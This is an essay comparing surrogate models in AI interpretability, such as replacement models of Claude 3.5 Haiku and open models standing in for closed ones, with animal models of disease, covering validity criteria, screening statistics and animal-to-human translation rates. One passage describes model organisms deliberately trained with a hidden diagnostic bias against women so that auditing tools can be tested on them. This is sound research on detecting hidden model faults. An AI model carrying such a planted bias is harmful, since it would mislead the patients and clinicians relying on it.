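# Surrogate models in interpretability and the animal model problem in biomedicine

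## Surrogates, targets and the inference between them

Researchers often study one system, the surrogate, to learn about another, the target. In biomedicine, the surrogates are often animals. Green, in *Animal Models of Human Disease* (2024), puts the number used in preclinical research and drug testing at several hundred million a year, about 120 million of them mice and rats. Interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, also relies on surrogates, because the language models people use are either too complex to analyze directly or closed to outsiders. Both fields must decide how much they can infer about the target from a finding about the surrogate.

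In 2002 a team in Boston reported that minocycline, an antibiotic, helped mice with a form of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The mice carried mutations in the gene SOD1, which also cause some human cases. Minocycline delayed their movement problems by several weeks and lengthened their lives slightly. It also blocked the release of a molecule that sets off cell death, which gave the team a mechanism for the benefit. In a later trial of 412 patients, those on minocycline got worse faster over nine months than those on placebo, losing 1.30 points a month on the standard scale of function compared with 1.04.

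The interpretability case concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers Austin. It could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. To find out which, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a replacement model, a copy of Claude in which some parts are replaced by imitations that are easier to interpret. In the copy, they found a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut alongside it. When they suppressed the units for Texas in the original model and switched on units for California, it answered Sacramento.

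Lindsey and colleagues could examine their target model and intervene on it directly. The ALS researchers had to give the drug to patients to find out whether the animal results held in humans. Someone outside Anthropic who wants to know how Claude works is in a worse position than either group, because they can neither inspect Claude's internals nor run the decisive experiment on it.

### The shared inference

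Both cases rest on the same argument:

1. A finding holds in the surrogate.
2. The surrogate resembles the target in the respects that matter for that finding.
3. So the finding holds in the target.

This is an analogical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes as citing accepted similarities between two systems to support a further one. The premises make the conclusion more or less likely, but never certain. The philosopher Chris Swoyer calls drawing claims about a thing from a representation of it "surrogative reasoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) adds that a bad model of something is still a model of it. Someone can declare that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar and learn nothing about Madagascar. Similarly, calling a mouse "a model of ALS" doesn't establish whether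 a drug that helps the mouse will help a patient.

Most of the difficulty is therefore in the second premise, and the later history of SOD1 rodents shows how much depends on the phrase "respects that matter". Tofersen is a short synthetic strand of nucleic acid that makes cells destroy the messenger RNA for SOD1 protein. It reduced muscle loss and lengthened survival in rodents with SOD1 mutations, and researchers then tested it in people with ALS caused by SOD1 mutations. *Tofersen and other antisense oligonucleotides in ALS* (Ludolph and Wiesenfarth, 2025) reports that in the placebo-controlled part of the main trial, tofersen lowered the protein and a blood marker of nerve damage but had no significant effect on function at six months. The effect on function became significant only at 52 weeks, by which time the placebo group had also switched to the drug. *From Vision to Validation* describes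 a later French study of 46 patients on tofersen, whose average decline slowed from 0.53 to 0.22 points a month, but the study had no randomised control group.

Ludolph and Wiesenfarth conclude that the rodents did predict the human response. One reason they give is that mutant SOD1 is an important cause of the disease in both species. That is not true of ALS in general. More than 95% of patients have deposits of a different protein, TDP-43, and there is good evidence that the SOD1 form arises differently. The rodents therefore shared a cause with the patients given tofersen, but probably not with most of those given minocycline. This may not be the whole reason minocycline failed, because many of these mice also carry the mutant gene in far larger doses than any patient does. But it does show that we can judge the SOD1 mouse as a surrogate only once we know what claim it has to support.

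### Outputs, mechanisms and conditions

The second premise involves three separate questions. The first is whether the surrogate produces the same outputs as the target, the second is whether it produces them by the same internal steps, and the third is whether both still hold under the conditions the claim is about. For a drug, those conditions might be an elderly patient taking several other medicines. For a language model, they are the real inputs, tools and settings of the deployed model.

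Outputs are the easiest to compare, but matching outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the paths of the planets very well by fitting circles upon circles to them, but didn't explain why the planets move as they do. People do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with simple carries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small transformer learned to do the same task with Fourier transforms, and that researchers worked out its method only afterwards.

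The difference matters because of the third question, though it might not if prediction were the only goal. Newton's mechanics worked far outside the domain he devised it for, as theories with the right mechanism usually do. A surrogate that produces the target's outputs by a different mechanism matches the target where someone has checked, but could differ from it anywhere else.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the replacement models behind the Dallas result, and their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, gives an unusually clear case of inference from surrogate to target. For any one prompt, they can make the replacement model match the original exactly by adding its errors back in. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve that matches a complicated one at a single point and moves away from it farther out. To see how far the two models diverge, they disturb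 both in the same way and compare the responses. They use the agreement between the responses to measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the target.

### Inside a language model

To follow what the surrogates in interpretability replace, one needs names for the parts. The language models in question are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and it produces new tokens one at a time. Each token in the prompt starts out as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes something and adds it to the vector. The running total at each position is the residual stream. With n layers, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write it as a plain sum, here spelled out:

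hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and each layer adds two terms: a, from attention, which moves information between positions, and m, from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "is". That position starts with no information about Dallas, so attention must bring it there. After the final layer, the model rescales the vector and compares it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

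Replacement models depend on the residual stream being a sum, which lets a researcher replace a single term with an imitation and run the rest of the model as before.

The neurons inside the MLP layers are a natural place to look for an explanation. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector. Early researchers were encouraged by neuroscience, which had long treated the individual neuron as the basic unit. But most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Reading a model would be laborious but straightforward if each neuron stood for only one. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Sharkey and colleagues report that larger parts of the model are no easier to interpret.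 Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, are also polysemantic, and some representations seem to stretch across several layers.

Interpretability researchers therefore train new units, called features, which are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name. The "Texas" units in the Dallas case are features. Features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they can still respond to unrelated concepts. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

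### Surrogates for a neural network

Explaining one model with another is an older idea. Suppose a bank decides on loans using a black box, a model whose workings nobody can inspect. An analyst can feed it thousands of applications, record its decisions, and train a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) to make the same ones. The analyst then reads the tree. LIME, a method from 2016, does something similar on a smaller scale. It varies a single application and fits a simple weighted formula to the black box's outputs near that application.

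In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) class such surrogate models as after-the-fact explanations, and warn that these can be misleading and unstable, and are open to manipulation. They also describe the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. A tree that copies the bank's decisions might use postcodes where the black box uses income, and agreement on the decisions would not reveal the difference.

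Work on language models mostly uses other surrogates, which differ in why they resemble their targets. A replacement model does so because it is built to. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a wide network with few features active at once, to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs. They then run the original model with the transcoder in place of those layers and leave attention unchanged. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Even the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas example is one of these successes. They treat findings from the replacement model as hypotheses about Claude until they have tested them in Claude itself.

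Building a replacement model requires full access to the target, which outsiders do not have for most widely used models. They can instead study a different, open model and hope the result carries over. Chlenski and colleagues, a team at Meta, call this the surrogate problem. Nobody built the open model to imitate the closed one, so any resemblance has to come from similar designs and training, and researchers have to measure it. This is difficult when the closed model's interface returns little besides text. Some providers also supply the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but the team had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they supplied none. Among the eleven models the team compared, pairs that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences of the prompt had produced it.

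A model organism, in AI, is a language model that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can study it. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Since the researchers planted the bias themselves, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it, which is rarely possible when nobody knows a model's faults in advance. They then infer from the tool's success on the organism that it will work on deployed models, which assumes, as Wang and colleagues point out, that the organism is representative of them. Training can make the organism less representative. One organism, trained to answer a car-buying question with only yes or no, gave no reasons when asked to explain itself, so a tool's failure on it might reflect that damage more than a flaw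 in the tool. The target of the inference may also not exist yet, if no deployed model is known to have the planted behaviour.

### Model organisms and models of disease

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it has a rather different meaning. Green distinguishes two uses of animals. Model organisms in the biologist's sense are species that laboratories have standardised in order to study general features of living things. They need not have any connection to medicine, and one of the best known is a plant, the thale cress *Arabidopsis*. Researchers use animal models of human disease to learn about human illness, often as substitutes for patients. The same species can serve both purposes. Researchers use mice to study general genetics, and also engineer them to develop conditions resembling Parkinson's disease or diabetes.

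The two uses need different arguments. A biologist who studies how an embryo develops in one species can treat that species as a sample from a wider class because evolution has conserved many basic mechanisms across the class. Conservation gives much weaker support to inferences about disease. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, two philosophers whose work Green discusses, call the assumption that common descent implies similar causes the "modeler's phylogenetic fallacy". They argue that relatedness can give researchers reason to look for a mechanism in humans but cannot establish that it is there. Researchers who want to compare the mechanisms directly often face the extrapolator's circle, in which they would already need to know the human mechanism they are using the animal to discover.

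AIDS research in the 1980s and 1990s shows that a close genetic relative can be a poor surrogate. Chimpanzees seemed the obvious choice because they share about 99% of their protein-coding sequences with humans, but the ones researchers infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms seen in people. (Later work found that wild chimpanzees with related viruses do sometimes fall ill.) Scientists turned to macaques, cats and genetically altered rodents, which are more distantly related to humans but each reproduced some part of the disease.

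Despite its name, a model organism in AI is closer to an animal model of disease. Researchers induce a particular condition in it to learn about that condition elsewhere. They often start from the same kind of base model that developers turn into products, so the surrogate is closely related to its target. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans too, yet findings in chimpanzees don't always carry over to humans.

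## How biomedicine judges whether an animal is a good model

Researchers need other ways to choose between animal models because relatedness to humans does not make an animal a good surrogate. The criteria they use most come from research on depression. In *The validity of animal models of depression*, Willner (1984) reviewed eighteen models and judged them on three kinds of validity. Face validity is how closely the animal's condition resembles the patient's, for example in its symptoms. Construct validity is how far the animal's condition has the same causes as the patient's. Predictive validity is how well results in the animal predict results in people.

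Willner could assess only six of the eighteen animal models of depression for all three of predictive, face and construct validity. He could assess seven others for predictive validity and face validity, meaning some resemblance to depression, and five for predictive validity alone. A 1969 list of criteria had included similarity to the human disorder in causes and biochemistry. Willner thought neither criterion was usable for judging models of depression, because researchers still disagreed about the causes and biochemistry of depression in people. Construct validity has the same problem, and authors have since defined the term in at least five ways.

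### One model on three criteria

*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (Van den Berg, 2022) illustrates the criteria with learned helplessness. In the original experiment, the psychologist Martin Seligman gave some dogs electric shocks they could not escape. When these dogs could later escape, they passively accepted the shocks. The usual interpretation is that they had learned that nothing they did would help. According to the theory built on this result, people become depressed because they believe they are helpless.

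The learned helplessness model does well on predictive validity. Willner wanted a model to respond to every antidepressant, whatever its type, and not to drugs that don't help patients. He also wanted the drugs' order of potency in the model to match their order in patients, judged by clinical dose. Several types of antidepressant reversed helplessness, and drugs known to be ineffective did not, though researchers had not tested every drug likely to give a false positive. The drugs they tested differed too little in potency to rank them meaningfully.

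The learned helplessness model of depression has mixed face validity. Helpless animals show many signs that resemble symptoms of depression, but psychiatrists also associate helplessness with other disorders, and it is unclear which subgroup of depressed patients the animals resemble.

Construct validity is the hardest to establish because it depends on two causal claims. The animals must have learned something like "nothing I do helps", and that belief must cause depression in people. A dog that stays put might instead be worn out by the shocks, and a patient's sense of helplessness might result from the depression. Willner still placed the rat version of learned helplessness among the four strongest of the eighteen models.

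Another of the four models, which separates infant monkeys from their mothers, has a stronger case for sharing a cause with the human disorder. The infants first scamper and cry, then become inactive, much as young children do when they lose contact with their mothers. But there was no consensus on how this childhood condition relates to depression in adults. As with the SOD1 mouse and ALS, the model's validity depends on which patients it is meant to represent.

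### Passing one test and failing another

Some rats kill mice, and imipramine, an early antidepressant, stops them. The killing does not resemble depression, so the test has no face validity. Yet it responded to several families of antidepressant, including mianserin, a newer drug that many other tests missed. It also responded to stimulants and some antihistamines, and Willner rated its predictive validity as moderate. The SOD1 mouse has the opposite profile. It resembles ALS patients in some ways, but Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018) point out in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* that this does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

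A model can also show predictive validity for the wrong reason. Most antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine in animals, and laboratories used this effect to screen for new ones. The drugs seem to do this by slowing the breakdown of amphetamine in the liver, so that more of it reaches the brain, which has little to do with relieving depression. Mianserin and trazodone, which differ in structure from the older antidepressants, don't strengthen amphetamine's effects, so a laboratory that relied on this test would have discarded two drugs that work.

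The oldest animal model of depression used reserpine, a drug that makes animals cold and immobile and closes their eyes. Older antidepressants warm the animals and open their eyes, and for years laboratories screened candidate drugs for these effects. The test also missed the antidepressants mianserin and trazodone, and it gave positive results for LSD.

These failures show the weakness of validating a model with drugs already in use. The known drugs may share some property, such as an effect on the liver, that the model detects and that a drug with a new mechanism lacks. They are also a biased sample if researchers found them with the same test, since a drug discovered through reserpine reversal will pass it. And this kind of validation is impossible for a disease with no effective treatment. Construct validity matters most in these cases. If the animal's condition has the same cause as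 the patient's, researchers have at least some reason to expect a new kind of drug that acts on that cause to work in both.

### What a positive result is worth

Even an animal model that sorts drugs fairly well can produce mostly false leads. Suppose 5% of candidate drugs work, and the animal test has 80% sensitivity (it passes 80% of the drugs that work) and 80% specificity (it rejects 80% of those that don't). Of 2,000 candidates, 100 work and 1,900 don't. The test passes 80 of the first group and 380 of the second, so its positive predictive value, the share of passed drugs that work, is 80 out of 460, or about 17%.

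Raising specificity to 95% cuts the false positives from 380 to 95, and about 46% of positives are then real. Raising sensitivity to 95% instead helps much less, because it adds only 15 real drugs to the 460, and the share rises to 20%. When most candidates are duds, the test's errors on the duds dominate the result. The share also depends heavily on how many candidates work to begin with, as these figures for a test with 80% sensitivity show:

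| Candidates that truly work | Positives that are real, at 80% specificity | Positives that are real, at 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, write the calculation as a ratio, which makes it easy to follow drugs through several tests. Each test multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. In the example, the ratio starts at 1 to 19. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity multiplies it by 80/20, or 4, to give 4 to 19. A second such test would bring it to 16 to 19, the same ratio as the single test with 95% specificity, but the two tests together would lose 36 of the 100 working drugs instead of 20.

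That calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Two similar mouse models may well give wrong results for the same drugs. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can even lower the share of real positives, if its results correlate closely with the first test's but poorly with the human outcome. Agreement between two animal models is therefore not enough to validate either.

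### Better models or more compounds

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research had become much less efficient even as its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.

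In their model, every candidate has a score on the surrogate, Y, and a score for how well it would do in people, R. Both scores follow bell curves. The correlation between them, ρ, is the surrogate's predictive validity, now measured across all candidates and not only known drugs. Developers take forward candidates that score at least yₜ on the surrogate, and a candidate truly works if its human score is at least rₜ. The positive predictive value is then:

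PPV = P(Y ≥ yₜ and R ≥ rₜ) / P(Y ≥ yₜ)

Screening more compounds lets developers require a higher surrogate score, but each tenfold increase raises the threshold by less than the one before. If they screen 100 compounds for each one they take forward, they can require a score about 2.3 standard deviations above average. The threshold rises to about 3.1 with 1,000 compounds, 3.7 with 10,000, and 4.3 with 100,000.

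Only part of that gain carries over to patients. A compound that scores y standard deviations above average on the surrogate will, on average, score ρy standard deviations above average in people. At a correlation of 0.5, screening 100,000 compounds instead of 10,000 raises the expected human score at the bar by about 0.27 standard deviations. Improving the correlation to 0.6 while still screening 10,000 raises it by about 0.37, because the higher correlation multiplies the whole surrogate score. A higher correlation also makes human results scatter less around the values predicted from the surrogate.

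Suppose that 1% of candidates would work and developers take forward the best one in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 35%. Screening ten times as many compounds raises it to 46%, while improving the correlation to 0.6 raises it to 52%. Matching the better surrogate through screening alone would take between ten and a hundred times as many compounds. More screening helps little when the surrogate is very poor. At a correlation of 0.1, screening ten times as many compounds raises the predictive value only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

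Scannell and Bosley found that raising correlation by 0.1 helps more than a tenfold increase in screening across much of the range they examined, and sometimes offsets a hundredfold one. Several mediocre tests don't easily replace one good one. In one case, one candidate in ten would work and each test alone passes one in ten. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 then needs 14 candidates for each true positive, while two tests at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70. Both combinations still end with a lower share of true positives among the candidates that pass.

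The result depends on good candidates being rare, as they are early in drug discovery, and it is less relevant once drugs reach human trials. It doesn't depend much on assuming bell curves, since other distributions often gave similar answers. It is less certain whether the result explains the historical decline. Scannell and Bosley suggest that researchers have little reason to keep using a good model once it has yielded effective drugs, but keep using bad models because the diseases are still uncured.

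Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) offer antibiotics as evidence in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Tests of a few hundred compounds in infected animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets in the late 1990s. This fits the hypothesis, but the later searches also had to find drugs better than the antibiotics already on sale, which makes successes rarer however good the test is.

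Researchers can rarely measure how well an animal model's results correlate with human outcomes. Developers give people only the few candidates that passed the earlier tests, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Even if the compounds tested in people were a representative sample, researchers would need hundreds of them to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

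A single correlation also wouldn't show where a model works. For decades, cancer researchers tested drugs on fast-growing tumour cells, in dishes or grafted into rodents. The drugs they found worked well in some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but had limited use in most others. Some blood cancers double in mass within four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Scannell and colleagues want developers to state such limits for every model, as physicists do for Newton's mechanics, which they apply to moons but not to electrons.

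### Scoring an animal model

Researchers can seldom measure predictive validity directly, so they have built tools that estimate how good a model is from what they know about it. Regulators standardise much of the safety testing in animals but leave the choice of efficacy model largely to developers. In *A standardised framework to identify optimal animal models for efficacy assessment*, Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2019) found face, construct and predictive validity too open to interpretation to settle that choice, because different teams apply them to different features of a disease. They reviewed about 80 publications on validating animal models and grouped the features those publications relied on into eight domains to create the Framework to Identify Models of Disease (FIMD).

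| Domain | What FIMD asks |
|---|---|
| Epidemiology | Does the model show the disease in the relevant sexes and age groups? |
| Symptoms and natural history | Does it match the symptoms, onset, progression, duration and severity? |
| Genetics | Does the species have the relevant genes, with the same alterations and similar activity? |
| Biochemistry | Does it have the biomarkers of the human disease, and do they behave the same way? |
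| Aetiology | Does the disease have a similar cause? |
| Histology | Do the affected tissues look alike under a microscope? |
| Pharmacology | Do drugs that work in people work in the animal, and do those that fail in people fail? Have researchers tried drugs with different mechanisms? |
| Endpoints | Do animal studies measure outcomes that correspond to those in clinical trials, by comparable methods? |

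Each domain is worth 12.5 points out of 100. Ferreira and colleagues used equal weights as a stopgap because they had too little data to set better ones. A model whose disease has the wrong cause therefore loses no more points than one whose disease affects the wrong ages and sexes, though the wrong cause could matter far more when testing a drug meant to act on that cause.

Ferreira and colleagues tried the framework on two models of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease caused by mutations in a single gene. The mdx mouse, the most common model, scored 67.8, and a golden retriever with muscular dystrophy scored 65.4. The totals are close, but the answers for the two animals matched on fewer than half of the questions. The dog scored better on symptoms, the course of the disease and the state of the muscle. The mouse scored better on pharmacology and endpoints, mostly because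 there was more evidence about it, with 32 drug studies against three for the dog. They concluded that the dog would probably give more useful results for drugs meant to slow muscle degeneration, despite its lower total.

For this reason, Scannell, Ferreira and colleagues prefer a scorecard that shows strengths and weaknesses separately. They estimate that to combine even three ratings into one reliable score, researchers would need about 70 models whose quality they already knew from an independent measure. To fill in the scorecard for Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt FIMD's questions and then a week or two for each rodent model.

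The Animal Model Quality Assessment gives red, amber and green ratings with written reasons. *Translational assessment instruments for preclinical to first-in-human decision-making* (Straccia, Azilagbetor and colleagues, 2026) mapped 19 tools for judging preclinical evidence, including this one and FIMD, and found that few compared their ratings with what later happened in people. Ferreira and colleagues had proposed such a comparison for FIMD in 2019. They suggested scoring many models, checking how well each had predicted the effects of drugs in patients, and giving more weight to the answers associated with correct predictions.

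## How often animal findings hold in people, and why they fail

Tools such as FIMD estimate how well an animal model should predict results in patients. A more direct check is to count how many treatments tested in animals later worked in people. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) made the broadest such count in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They gathered 122 systematic reviews on whether treatments carry over from animals to patients, covering 54 diseases and 367 therapies, some of them non-drug. For each therapy, the team looked for the first animal study, the first study in people, the first randomised trial and any approval.

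The headline figures cover only the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old, because newer therapies have had little time to reach patients. About 50% of the 281 reached some kind of study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% were approved. Across all 367 therapies, the shares were 45%, 36% and 4% (14 therapies).

Among therapies that got that far, the median time from the first animal study was five years to a study in people, seven to a randomised trial and ten to approval. The ten-year figure is very uncertain because it rests on few cases. For 49 therapies, the first animal study came after the first study in people, so it could not have predicted the first human result.

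The averages also depend heavily on one group of diseases. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for stroke, cardiac arrest and other circulatory conditions, and only about 1% of those won approval, compared with about 10% of the other 115.

### How 86% agreement fits with 5% approval

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This figure is a ratio of two percentages, so it does not mean that 86% of the therapies that work in animals also work in people. For each of 62 therapies with at least five animal studies, the team divided the percentage of human studies with positive results by the percentage of animal studies with positive results. If 80% of a drug's animal studies and 70% of its human studies were positive, its ratio would be 0.875. The pooled ratio for the 62 therapies was 0.86.

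A high ratio does not show that a therapy works. A drug with positive results in half its animal studies and half its human studies would have a ratio of 1, even though the evidence is mixed in both animals and people. The human studies also included small early ones with no control group, and the team classed each result as positive or not according to how the study reported it. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. If the only human studies counted were randomised trials, the ratio of the overall shares would be about 0.64.

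The ratio also leaves out the size of the benefit. In one of the reviews, which covered a virus that kills cancer cells, 80% to 100% of tumours regressed in the animal experiments, compared with 0% to 24% in the human studies.

The results by field show how little the two figures have to do with each other. This table combines the shares that Ineichen and colleagues found for older therapies with the ratios from their smaller set of 62:

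| Field | Older therapies | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved | Ratio of positive results (therapies compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory disease, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% | 0.88 (12) |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% | 0.60 (7) |
| Musculoskeletal disease | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% | 0.67 (6) |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% | 0.66 (3) |
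| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.86 (62) |

Of the four fields, circulatory disease has the highest ratio and almost no approvals, while cancer has a low ratio and the highest approval rate. Most of these groups are too small to rank the fields with confidence, but they do show that a high ratio doesn't imply many approvals.

Ineichen and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. Useful treatments may be failing strict trials and regulatory review, or animal studies and early human studies may be unreliable in similar ways. They favour the second explanation. Melatonin and stem cells, for example, looked promising for stroke in animals and in early trials, but neither has become standard treatment.

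The approval figure doesn't show how many therapies would work in people, because half of the older ones never reached a human study. Sueur (2026) points out in *The 5% Problem* that a therapy can also miss approval because of poor funding, manufacturing problems or a badly designed trial. Sueur, who wants other methods to replace animal experiments, still thinks the true success rate is probably 5% or lower, because unpublished negative results inflate the apparent agreement between species. Ineichen and colleagues also suspect that their sample is too favourable, since researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where some therapies have already succeeded.

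Neither figure gives much information about treatments that failed in animals, so neither shows how well animal tests separate drugs that work from drugs that don't. For side effects, *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* compares five animal species with people using likelihood ratios. In Scannell and Bosley's calculation, each test multiplied the odds by this ratio. Ineichen and colleagues' data on whether treatments work contain no comparable figure.

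### One group of treatments, several success rates

An older and much smaller set of treatments shows the same gap between agreement and approval. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that presented a finding as a promising new way to treat or prevent disease. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier success rates, reports that 16 of these ideas reached clinical trials and 12 had a positive result. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* reports that regulators had licensed five by 2002, and only one was in common use for its licensed purpose. So 75% of the ideas tested in trials had a positive result, but only about 5% of all 101 were licensed and about 1% came into common use.

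In a more recent review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) compared definitions. They followed 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for acute injuries in small animals, mostly rats and mice. The injuries included burns, spinal cord damage and brain trauma. About 20% of the studies tested a treatment that went on to human trials for the same or a related use. From these, they identified 83 drugs whose later history they could classify.

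Only three of the 83 drugs (3.6%) won approval as the first of their kind for the condition tested in animals. Four less clear-cut approvals for that condition raise the share to 8.4%. Another five drugs won approval only in certain countries, and 29 won it for a different condition. Counting all of these as successes gives 49%, but a drug's approval for preventing transplant rejection doesn't show that a rat model of brain injury predicted anything about brain injury in people.

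The 3.6% isn't directly comparable with Ineichen and colleagues' 5%, because all of Entwistle and colleagues' 83 drugs had reached human trials, while half of the older therapies in the 2024 review had not. A closer comparison is between the 8.4% and the 8.5% approval rate among therapies in the 2024 review that reached people (14 of 165). The near match is partly luck, since the true rate behind the 8.4% could plausibly lie anywhere from 4% to 16%.

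Entwistle and colleagues also found that a large body of encouraging animal research did not guarantee success in people. Of the brain injury studies they examined, 12 tested progesterone, and they counted half of these as leading to human trials. Two large trials, with 882 and 1,195 patients, then found progesterone no better than placebo.

### Opposite conclusions from the same genes

Researchers can also compare how mice and people respond to an injury, without waiting for drugs to succeed or fail. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) did this for severe inflammation in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. Nearly 150 trials had tested drugs to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. The team measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy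 volunteers given a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared the results with those from mice with similar injuries or given the toxin.

The researchers selected genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people, and found 4,918 with a measured mouse counterpart. Of these genes, 97% changed in the same direction in the injured patients as in the burned patients, and the sizes of the changes matched closely (R² of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1). Between people and mice, R² was at most 0.09, and only 47% to 63% of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

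Takao and Miyakawa's *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015) analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs of improving*, the main difference was that Takao and Miyakawa looked at genes that had changed significantly in both species. Asian Scientist's *Same Data, Different Conclusion* (2014) reports that 77% to 93% of these genes changed in the same direction.

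An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 800 of them barely respond and move up or down at random, so about 400 match the human direction by chance. The other 200 respond strongly, and 170 of those match. Seok and colleagues' selection would give about 570 matches out of 1,000, or 57%. Takao and Miyakawa's would give 170 out of 200, or 85%.

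The 800 genes that barely change matter if the goal is a mouse that reproduces the whole human response, but someone studying a gene already known to respond in both species can reasonably ignore them. A researcher who has only mouse data can't use the 85% figure, because choosing the genes requires the human results. Seok and colleagues came closer to that researcher's position when they repeated their analysis starting with the genes that responded in mice. The correlations involving mice rose only slightly, to an R² of at most 0.22.

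Gene activity also returned towards normal faster in the mice, within hours to four days, than in the patients, where it took one to six months or more. Seok and colleagues' correlations don't capture this difference because they use each gene's largest change, whenever it occurred. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment* attributes the contradictory conclusions to the lack of standard methods for such comparisons, which leaves researchers free to choose which genes to count.

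A treatment can also help both animals and people but have a much smaller effect in people. In a set of studies on amino acid supplements during pregnancy, the mother's blood pressure fell by about 24 mmHg in animals and 4 mmHg in people. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Huang, Pawel and colleagues used these figures to simulate animal and human studies under 648 sets of conditions, then applied nine measures of whether a result had carried over. No measure was best in every case. One, which pools the animal and human results, often indicated success when there was strong evidence of a benefit in only one species.

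### Bias and small samples

A drug that seemed to help mice may fail in patients because mice differ from people, or because it never helped the mice. Minocycline, the antibiotic that made ALS patients worse, is a possible example of the second. In 2008, Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested it in SOD1 mice, along with several other drugs that had reportedly lengthened the animals' lives. They designed their experiments to control for differences such as sex and litter, and found no survival benefit from any of the drugs. They concluded that most of the published benefits were probably noise.

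Small groups make such noise likely. Suppose survival among untreated mice has a standard deviation of ten days, and a drug adds three days on average. With ten mice in each group, the difference between the groups must exceed about nine days to be statistically significant, so any experiment that finds a significant benefit will overstate the drug's effect at least threefold. With 100 mice in each group, a difference of just under three days is enough.

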